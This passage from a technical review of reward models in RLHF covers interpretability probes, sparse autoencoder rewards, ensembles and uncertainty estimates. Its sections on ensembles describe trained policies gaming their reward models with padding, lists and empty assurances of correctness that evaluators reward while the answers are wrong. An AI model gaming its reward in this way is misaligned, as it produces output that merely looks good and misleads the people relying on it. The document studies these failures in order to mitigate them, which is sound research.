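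A researcher can also intervene on individual neurons before the last activation. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) do this with a method called CIRM in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They measure five style features of each response: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of its words that also occur in the prompt. They find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature over 500 examples from RewardBench, and fix those neurons at their median values whenever the reward model scores a response. Two responses that differ in length then produce the same values in the length neurons, so any remaining difference in score must come through other neurons.

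They tried this on two reward models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. A search over settings selected about 21,000 neurons in the first (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in the second (0.1%). The table compares CIRM with a simple length penalty. The first two columns give accuracy on RM-Bench. For the last two, they used the reward model to choose preference pairs, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on those pairs with DPO, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the trained policy's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own.

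| Reward model | Better answer has richer style | Better answer has plainer style | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7 | 45.7 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| GRM with length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| GRM with CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 41.9 | 50.1 |
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 49.8 | 37.8 | 49.7 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 39.5 | 51.2 |

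The length penalty mostly reduces errors in one column while adding them in the other. CIRM avoids this but has little effect on accuracy. On RewardBench it raised overall accuracy by 0.2 points for GRM and 0.1 for FsfairX, and on RM-Bench it left FsfairX's accuracy unchanged in the cases where style misleads. The trained policies improved more than the benchmark scores would suggest, although the plain win rate fell slightly when the policy was Gemma 2 9B and GRM chose the pairs.

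Shinoda and colleagues stress that their small reward models produced policies as good as those from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But FsfairX's policy matched the larger model's on the plain win rate without any intervention (49.7 against 49.6), so CIRM explains only part of this result.

The style neurons were mainly in the early layers. A network has to detect line breaks and asterisks before it can use them, so a neuron there may track bold text but have little to do with the reward. Later layers may also recover the same information from neurons that the method didn't change. Either explanation would fit the small effects.

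### Probes as a benchmark

While the studies described so far used probes to repair a reward model, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) use them to evaluate one in *Probing Preference Representations*. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six dimensions of quality: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, they freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its last activation to predict labels from existing datasets of rated responses. The easy version has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a middle one. High accuracy means the activation contains information about that dimension in a form that a linear reward head could use.

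GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best of the listed public reward models, averages 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, and no reward model leads on every dimension. The averages don't show how poorly the benchmark distinguishes the models on complexity. Five of the eleven public reward models score exactly 90.9% on the easy version of that dimension, and four more are within 0.2 points of that. Such close agreement between unrelated networks very likely means that their classifiers nearly always chose the more common label. Harmlessness distinguishes the reward models much better, with scores from 54.5% to 90.9%.

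To see whether the benchmark predicts results in training, the researchers built ten reward models from two Llama models and five amounts of preference data, and trained a policy against each with PPO. On every dimension, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. This test was easier than the one in which RewardBench 2 did much worse, because the ten reward models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size and amount of data, and more data would improve both the probes and the policies. A comparison across developers, like the one used for RewardBench 2, would be more informative.

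The researchers also use the activations to explain single scores, a method they call inference-time probing. For each dimension they group the activations of rated responses into clusters and note the centre of each. When the reward model scores a new response, they measure the distance

d = ‖h − c‖

from its activation h to each centre c. They read a short distance as a sign that the score relies on that dimension. The prompt "How to make a pipe bomb?", for example, lands near the harmlessness centres.

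The two-dimensional example shows why that reading goes too far. The distance depends only on h, so it would be the same for any reward head, including one that ignored harm completely. It shows that the network represents the exchange as similar to other exchanges about harm. To show that the score relies on the harmlessness directions, the researchers would have to remove them and check whether the score changes.

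The distance may be more useful as a measure of confidence. If a response lies far from every centre, the rated data contain nothing like it, so there is less reason to trust its score. In a PPO run, the researchers discarded every sample whose nearest centre was more than 140 units away. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy beat the starting model on 62.5% of prompts, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of samples at random. The random control rules out a benefit from smaller batches, but the win rates come from a single training seed.

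### Scores that come with names

Some reward models are designed to produce labelled scores. ArmoRM, which served as the gold reward in several of the experiments on held-out accuracy, computes 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A small network uses the prompt to set how much each score counts towards the final reward. If the labels are accurate, anyone can see why a response scored well.

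An unreviewed forum post tested whether reward heads measure the attributes they are named after. Its figures are best treated as an indication of the problem. On 800 preference pairs from Anthropic's public data, the helpfulness head scored the preferred response higher only 43% of the time, and the verbosity head 39%. On pairs built from a different dataset to differ mainly in the rated attribute, the verbosity head was right 95% of the time and the helpfulness head 67%. But the safety head scored the more helpful response higher in 71% of the helpfulness pairs, more often than the helpfulness head did. The helpfulness and correctness heads' scores had a correlation of 0.94 across responses.

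The low figure for verbosity on Anthropic's data doesn't count against the label, because if people preferred the shorter answers, a head that measures verbosity should score those answers lower. The overlap between heads is more serious, if it holds up. A head can respond to the attribute in its name and just as much to three others, so a developer who turns up "safety" turns up the others too.

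### Splitting activations into many features

Probes and labelled heads both depend on someone naming the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

z = TopK(E(h − b)), ĥ = D z + b

The encoder E turns the activation into thousands of feature strengths, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is a dictionary entry, a direction in activation space, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the error in rebuilding the activation. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and researchers hope that each will end up with a single meaning. They identify that meaning afterwards, usually by prompting a language model to describe the feature from the texts that activate it most.

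Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the reward out of such features. Their design, SARM, takes five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences and only the last token of each sentence, where they expect the meaning of the whole sentence to collect. For the 8-billion-parameter model the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.
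2. Discard all layers above the middle one.
3. Attach the encoder and freeze it.
4. Add a reward head with one weight per feature, so that the reward is z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … .
5. Train the head and the remaining layers on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Each reward is then the exact sum of at most 192 feature contributions, and nobody has to rate responses on separate dimensions. GPT-4o described the features. A feature described as calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight. To test whether they could control the reward, the researchers picked the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The rewards of preferred responses to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 rose, while those of all other responses, including the rejected responses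 to the same prompts, hardly changed.

Because the reward is a sum, changing a feature's weight necessarily affects every response in which that feature is active, and no others. The experiment shows that this feature is active mainly in responses that match its description. This is evidence that the label is accurate, but for only one feature out of 65,536.

The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model of ordinary design. Zhang and colleagues call this the best result overall, but their comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, whose leading model averages 84.1. As a control, they replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, and the score was 68.4. The trained features help, but the model keeps most of its accuracy without them, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the features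 are meaningful. The layers below the frozen encoder also keep changing in step 5, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not penalize a feature for taking on several meanings.

### Checking features by changing the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, leave the reward model as it is and use an autoencoder to inspect it. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerning safety, and then an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations three-quarters of the way up. For each feature they compared its total activation in the preferred responses, a⁺, with its total in the rejected ones, a⁻:

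s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative s on a scale from 1 to 5, and the 32 features rated 5 became the safety features.

The researchers tested the features by changing the training data. They scored each preference pair by how much more active the safe features, minus the unsafe ones, were in the preferred response than in the rejected one. If the features matter, flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retraining should damage only the reward model's judgement of safety, and removing the lowest-scoring pairs should improve it. They compared this method with choosing pairs at random and by the difference in reward. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the safety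 and chat parts of RewardBench, which was 94.9 and 89.1 before the data was changed.

| Change to the data | Random: safety / chat | By reward difference: safety / chat | SAFER: safety / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 0.5% of labels | 94.7 / 90.2 | 93.2 / 86.6 | 86.9 / 90.8 |
| Flip 5% of labels | 93.9 / 84.6 | 81.1 / 54.5 | 75.1 / 90.5 |
| Remove 4% of pairs | 94.3 / 92.7 | 94.5 / 91.9 | 96.5 / 90.9 |

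Flipping about 500 labels lowered safety accuracy by 8 points, while flipping even 5,000 left the chat score intact. The improvement from removing pairs is much less certain. It is 1.6 points here and 1.9 for the smaller model, but the smaller model's safety score also rose by 0.9 points when 0.5% of its labels were flipped at random, which cannot have caused a real improvement.

This shows that the features pick out the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. It does not quite show that the original reward model uses those features to compute its score. Testing that would require removing the features themselves. It would also help to compare the features with a simple search for refusals, which might find much the same pairs, since many of the selected ones probably pair a refusal with a harmful answer.

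### How far to trust the descriptions

Even the examples that researchers choose to publish raise doubts about the labels. In SARM, GPT-4o described one feature as ethical considerations, but the texts that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another feature, described as derogatory and offensive, activates on a mild joke about sausages in a bar. In SAFER, the top-ranked feature is described as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its s is +0.59, which by the formula means that it is more than 3.8 times as active in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones. It may activate on any discussion of harm, including refusals. A developer who trusted the description would give the feature a negative weight and penalise the safer answers.

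Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against people's. Both rated 500 randomly chosen features for relevance to safety, and their ratings matched exactly on more than 80% of them and never differed by more than 2 points. But relevance to safety is a coarse measure, since a feature for promoting harm and a feature for declining to help with it would both deserve a 5. The people and GPT-4o also saw the same activating texts, so their agreement shows that they read those texts in the same way, not that they could predict when a feature will be active.

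In a common test of feature descriptions, one language model writes a description and a second uses it to predict whether the feature is active on new texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits this test and five others from SAEBench, the standard collection of autoencoder benchmarks. Chanin repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked the scores as autoencoders trained, and, where possible, compared the scores with the truth. For that comparison, he used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how many each autoencoder had recovered.

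Two of the six tests failed, including spurious correlation removal, which is close to what a developer would want to do with a reward model. This test starts from a classifier trained on deliberately biased data, for example with only male doctors, sets the features most associated with gender to zero, and measures how much of the bias disappears. When it zeroed 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoders trained, which would imply that training made them worse. At large numbers of features, the score was also negatively correlated with true quality on the artificial data.

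The prediction test for descriptions gave stable results, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five seeds. Chanin could not check whether it measures the right thing, because artificial features have no meaning in words and so there was no true description to compare against. The test also separated similar autoencoders poorly. His most reliable test uses small probes trained on the features for 113 classification tasks, up from 5 in the original version.

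The audit used Gemma 2 2B, a general language model, not a reward model. The problem may be milder in a reward model, because researchers can measure a feature's effect there without relying on its description. They can set the feature to zero, rescore a set of preference pairs and see which pairs change order. If those pairs have nothing to do with the description, the description is wrong or incomplete, even if the activating texts seemed to support it.

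## Ensembles: what disagreement between reward models shows and misses

Probes and autoencoders are used to examine a single reward model, whereas an ensemble combines several reward models trained for the same task. Each member scores every response, and a rule such as taking the mean or the minimum turns the scores into one reward. If the members make different mistakes, a response that exploits one member's mistake will not raise the others' scores, so the combined reward is harder to exploit. The spread of the scores can also be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

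### How members differ and what that costs

Two training runs with the same data, settings and random seed would give practically the same reward model, so developers have to vary something. The table shows what they usually vary in an ensemble of k members.

| What varies | Training cost | Cost of scoring a response |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed in fine-tuning | k fine-tunings | k networks |
| Sample of preference pairs | k fine-tunings | k networks |
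| Pretraining run | k pretrainings and k fine-tunings | k networks |
| Small adapters added to one frozen network | k light fine-tunings | k passes through one stored network |
| Final linear layer on one shared network | one fine-tuning | about one pass |

The fine-tuning seed changes little more than the order of the data and the starting values of the reward head. Resampling gives each member its own random draw from the preference pairs. If the draw is as large as the dataset and allows repeats, it leaves out about 37% of the pairs. Separate pretraining runs change everything the network learned before fine-tuning, but they cost far more, and few developers could afford five at the size of a modern language model.

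### Centring the scores

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant C(x) undetermined for each prompt x, so each ensemble member can learn a different one. These constants don't affect how the mean score ranks responses to the same prompt, because they shift every response's mean by the same amount. They can change the ranking if the minimum score is used instead, as an example with three hypothetical members shows.

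| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Member 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Member 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Minimum after subtracting 5 from member 3 | −4.8 | −4.2 |

Subtracting 5 from both of member 3's scores changes none of its predictions about which answer people prefer. But its score is now always the lowest, so the ensemble's minimum always comes from this one mistaken member, and the wrong answer wins. Similarly, adding −5, 0 and 5 to the three members' scores would make the median always come from the member whose scores were unchanged. The standard deviation would then mostly reflect these constants rather than the members' disagreement about the answers.

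Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss for each preference pair:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + η × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

They set η to 0.01. The new term is zero when the two rewards sum to zero. If a member scores a pair 6 and 4, the penalty is 0.01 × (6 + 4)² = 1. If it scores the same pair 1 and −1, the penalty is zero, and the difference that predicts the label is still 2. The paper's formula adds the term to a log-likelihood that training maximises, which would push the rewards away from zero, so the sign is presumably a mistake. The term acts only on the training pairs, so the members' constants may still differ on unfamiliar prompts.

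### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, ran the main early study of ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five further seeds on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying helpfully in a conversation (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that agree with the article (XSum/NLI). The XSum/NLI reward models learned from labels on single examples instead of pairs, so they needed no centring.

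The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data but often chose different outputs in best-of-n sampling. When two of the largest reward models chose from the same 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not. On Helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 44%. Random choices would agree 6% of the time.

Reward models from the same pretraining run are also worse at detecting each other's mistakes. The researchers used each of the largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored its choice with the others. On average, the model that picked the summary gave it 2.88, models from the same pretraining run gave it 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. Models from the same run thus revealed less than half as much overestimation as models from other runs. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning,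 and it was also greater between pretraining runs than within one.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretraining run, while each member of a pretraining ensemble has its own. The table shows results for best-of-64 on TL;DR, using the mean of the members' scores. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected summary above one from the unoptimised policy.

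| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

In the table, ensembles help at every size, and separate pretraining runs help more than separate fine-tuning runs. But a developer could get a similar gain by training one larger model. An ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models has 3.85 billion parameters in total and does about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model, though on Helpfulness the ensemble does better, 79.2% to 77.9%.

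The choice of aggregation rule mattered less. For the largest pretraining ensemble on TL;DR, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean. The median and a rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean fell in between. At the smallest size, subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better than the plain mean (73.1% against 72.1%).

In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with pretraining ensembles. On TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 and trained each policy for the same number of steps. With 770-million-parameter reward models, the average reward from the larger T5 model fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for a fine-tuning ensemble, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for a pretraining ensemble. It fell for all three with the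 smallest reward models and rose for all three at 3 billion parameters, where both kinds of ensemble reached about 2.36.

These figures probably overstate the ensembles' performance, because the T5 model that scored the results was trained on the same preference data. The researchers repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation during reinforcement learning. It also showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-32 on Helpfulness.

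### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policies' writing that no ensemble prevented. They compared policies trained against a pretraining ensemble with policies each trained against a single member of that ensemble.

On Helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and no longer included numbers, since stating fewer facts leaves fewer to get wrong. Ensembles brought only small gains on that task, probably because every member rewarded the same simple strategy.

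There seem to be two different causes. Preferred TL;DR summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, so the reward models had learned a real but weak tendency, which optimisation exaggerated. The data contained no such tendency for lists, so the preference for lists must come from something else the members share, such as their architecture or the kind of text they were pretrained on.

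An invented example shows why disagreement gives little warning in the first case. Suppose five members learn from data in which longer answers are slightly better, and their rewards rise by 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every extra 100 words. If the policy adds 1,000 words of padding, the members' rewards rise by 9 to 11 points, which raises the mean by 10 and the standard deviation by only 0.7. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean would still add 9.3 points for the padding, and using the minimum would add 9. No member was trained on answers that were too long, so none has learned when longer answers stop being better.

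Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research showing that disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers is a good guide to uncertainty near the decision boundary but understates it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy's answers into that distant region. The researchers expect the same weakness in other uncertainty estimates that don't account for how far an input lies from the training data.

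Mixing unrelated reward models may not be enough either. Christian and colleagues studied ten public reward models built on two families of base models, and the models' rankings of topics were still more similar to one another than to people's rankings.

### What agreement can and cannot prove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem in mathematical form. In their simplest case, each member's error on a response is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. For the mean of k members,

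variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / k

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1) / k

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Averaging shrinks only the individual part, and disagreement measures only the individual part. The table applies the formulas to five members whose errors each have a total variance of 1.

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the ensemble's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
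|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The ensemble whose members agree most is also the least accurate, so low average disagreement is not evidence that the scores are right. Disagreement is still useful because, for a given shared error, a response is riskier when its scores are more spread out.

More members can't make up for shared errors. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of m combined scorers whose errors have correlation ρ and standard deviation s, when the signal they are trying to detect has size 1:

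accuracy = Φ(√(m / (s² (1 + ρ(m − 1)))))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. With s = 1, a single scorer is right 84% of the time, and five independent scorers are right 99% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers are right 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise that above 92%.

Best-of-n selection makes the error that ensemble members share worse. Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound on how much the score of the selected response overstates its true reward on average. If errors are normally distributed with variance v, the bound is √(2 v log n), ignoring any constant offset for the prompt. With n = 64, it is 1.3 for the independent members in the first row of the table and 2.8 for the members in the last row.

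*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if a proxy's preferences are close enough to those of the gold reward on responses from the unoptimised model, the gain from optimising the proxy carries over to the gold reward. The paper also derives how quickly averaging more reward models narrows the gap between proxy and gold reward. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, however, averaging can close only the part of the gap that comes from errors specific to individual models.

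They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that all members share. Suppose all five members score a list two points higher than the same content in prose. Lists may really be two points better, or they may be no better and all five members wrong by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside information about quality.

A single stronger judge is an imperfect source of that information, because any noise in its verdicts enters the calculated error of every member and looks exactly like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges solve this if their errors are independent. The researcher calculates the members' errors against each judge separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets, which cancels the judges' noise. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing judges that work differently, such as an exact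 checker and a language model, since two related language models would probably share errors.

### Cheaper ensembles

A five-member ensemble uses five times as much compute per reward as a single model, and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of rewards. Several designs are meant to keep the benefit of an ensemble with less compute.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear reward heads on a single 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of the three scores. They compared this with three complete reward models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. Over 15 passes of PPO, the two designs reached similar gold rewards and avoided most of the decline that a single reward model caused. They trained the three heads for one pass over the preference data and each complete model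 for three. They averaged results over three seeds but tested only one small model family.

The heads all take the same activation h as input, so their scores can differ only because they weight its contents differently. If the shared network represents a padded answer and a thorough one in the same way, each head gives both answers the same score.

A low-rank adapter adds weights to each layer of a model, and these weights are the product BA of two thin matrices. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five such adapters for one base model. The trained parameters equalled only 1.25% of the parameter count when the base model was Llama 2 7B, and 4.53% when it was the smaller OPT-350M.

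They found that adapters trained with different seeds alone were too similar. The ensemble's disagreement shot up early in reinforcement learning and then hardly distinguished good answers from over-optimised ones. Their remedy is to stack the five A matrices and have training raise the ratio

nuclear norm of the stack / Frobenius norm of the stack

The nuclear norm is the sum of the stack's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two adapters each have a single row of length 1, the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are at right angles. With this term, disagreement rose steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

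Accuracy improved on the Helpfulness data but hardly at all on TL;DR. With Llama 2 7B on Helpfulness, a single fully fine-tuned reward model reached 68.5%, the plain adapters 71.0% and the diversified ones 72.0%. With the OPT model on TL;DR, the figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%. The nuclear norm term rewards differences between weights, which need not produce different mistakes. Computing it also adds to the training time. Even with the diversified adapters, a policy trained on the mean reward over-optimised significantly, and the decline disappeared only when Zhai and colleagues also penalised the policy for disagreement.

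*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the ensemble members' weights instead of their scores. The members are copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and some start from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised training. Averaging each weight across the copies gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. This works because fine-tuning from the same pretrained model keeps the copies' weights close enough that networks with weights between theirs are accurate too. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that outputs nonsense.

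On summarisation, with PaLM models as policy, reward model and judge, a policy trained with the weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Averaging six models did better than averaging two, while averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. The conventional ensemble, which averages scores, had only two members because larger ones need more compute, so only the two-member versions are directly comparable. In that comparison, averaging weights still led to higher control rewards than averaging scores.

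Ramé and colleagues explain this advantage with a simplified model in which a fine-tuning run learns to use a certain feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many members gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging their weights gives it p², because averaging weakens both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it. A feature that 90% of runs learn then gets about 20 times the weight of one that 20% learn (0.81 against 0.04), instead of 4.5 times. This suppresses the quirks of individual runs, such as memorised labelling errors. When Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, weight averaging fitted the flipped labels much less closely than score averaging did. The model also implies that weight averaging does little to suppress errors that most runs share.

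Weight averaging keeps the full weight of any feature that every run learns (p = 1), so it would not reduce a bias toward lists that all the runs share. It also requires the runs to start from the same pretrained model, which rules out the separate pretraining runs that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best ensembles. Because it produces only one score, there is no disagreement to measure.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates an ensemble's variety inside one network. It copies the network's feed-forward layers, which hold most of a language model's weights, into eight "experts". One expert is always active with a weight of 0.75, and a small router activates two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on preference pairs, the method merges the experts into ordinary layers by a weighted average, with the averaging weights tuned on 1,000 of those pairs.

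For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, training took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single reward model and four for a four-member ensemble. Scoring a batch took 382 milliseconds, the same as for the single model, while the ensemble took 1,544. The resulting policies were close in quality to the ensemble's. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean of the four-member ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

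The method delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it, since the gold reward still fell after its peak. Its advantage over a single reward model is also hard to judge, because the single model was right on only 44.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, which is worse than guessing.

### Whether more diverse ensembles fix the problem

Reducing shared errors requires more varied ensemble members, but the designs that use less compute make members more alike. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether more variety helps is discouraging so far. Afrin and Shihab cite two 2025 studies that found correlated failures across large model families, so choosing members from different developers does not make their errors independent.

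Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried such a mixture in training in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their evaluators were language models prompted with the question "Is the answer correct?", not trained reward models, and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths problems. When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and its solutions were full of empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

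The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became noticeably smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. The policy had found templates that most of the evaluators rewarded even though the solutions were wrong. This is only one task with small evaluators, and a plain average is the least cautious way to combine their rewards. Still, the four models came from four developers, so they were more varied than five seeds of T5.

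Giving a single evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems helped more than adding three evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With the correct answer in 1% of the prompts, accuracy fell only slightly.

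## Uncertainty estimates from a single reward model

Scoring every response with five reward models can take five times as much compute as using one, so researchers also look for uncertainty estimates that need only a single model. The table lists the main methods. Few of them capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and a developer who wants to limit over-optimisation mostly needs the epistemic kind.

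| Method | What it needs | What it measures | Extra work per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | Embeddings of the training pairs | Epistemic uncertainty | One matrix product |
| Laplace approximation on adapters | Curvature of the training loss | Epistemic uncertainty | Gradient of the score |
| Dropout at test time | A dropout layer | Sensitivity to missing activations | Repeated passes through the layers after the dropout |
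| Mean-variance or quantile head | Numerical ratings | Aleatoric uncertainty | Almost none |
| Distributional Bradley-Terry model | Preference pairs | Mostly aleatoric uncertainty | Almost none |
| Conformal interval | Held-out responses with ratings | Total error on familiar data | Almost none |
| Repeated verdicts | A judge that writes out its verdict | Variation in the judge's own output | One generation per verdict |

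### A Bayesian last layer

In a standard reward model, the score is θ · z, where z is the embedding and θ holds the weights of the reward head. Ordinary training finds one θ. The Bayesian version measures how much the score varies across all values of θ that fit the preference pairs about equally well.

The calculation in *RewardUQ* starts from a prior, a bell curve over θ centred on zero with variance 1/λ in every direction. The preference pairs turn this into a posterior, the distribution of θ given the data, which has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting θ. This curve is narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is nearly flat. A matrix H records the steepness:

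H = λI + sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a score is then its standard deviation under the approximate posterior:

u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose embeddings have two entries, λ is 1, and the responses in each of 99 training pairs differ by one unit, only along the first axis. Each pair adds 1 to the top-left entry of H, so H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while a response at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. The training pairs provide a lot of information about the weight on the first axis but none about the weight on the second, which only the prior limits.

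The labels do not appear in this H. H would be the same whether the labellers were unanimous or evenly split, so u measures only epistemic uncertainty.

The exact Laplace formula multiplies each pair's term by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference. *RewardUQ* leaves this factor out, as some earlier work did, because the whole sum would need recomputing whenever θ changed. The factor is at most 0.25. Including it at that value would lower the top-left entry in the example from 100 to 25.75 and raise the uncertainty along the first axis from 0.1 to 0.2, without changing the uncertainty along the second. *RewardUQ* multiplies every u by one adjustable constant to get its confidence intervals, but this cannot correct the first axis without also changing the second.

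The method adds little computation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it requires one ordinary pass through the network plus a matrix-vector product. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that product takes about 17 million multiplications, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion for every token it processes.

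### The uncertainty of a difference

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning depend on how responses to the same prompt compare. The uncertainty of that comparison has to come from the difference between the two embeddings:

u(A, B) = √((z_A − z_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z_A − z_B))

To see why, take response A at (0.5, 3) and response B at (0, 3), with the same H as before and a weight of 2 on the first axis. A's reward is 1 point higher. Each score has an uncertainty of 3, nearly all of it from the second axis. But the two responses have the same value on that axis, so any error in its weight shifts both scores equally. The table gives the range for the preference probability, one standard deviation either side.

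| How the uncertainty of the difference is calculated | Uncertainty | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the two separate uncertainties | 6.0 | 1% to 99.9% |
| Treating the two errors as independent | 4.2 | 4% to 99.5% |
| Using the difference between the embeddings | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

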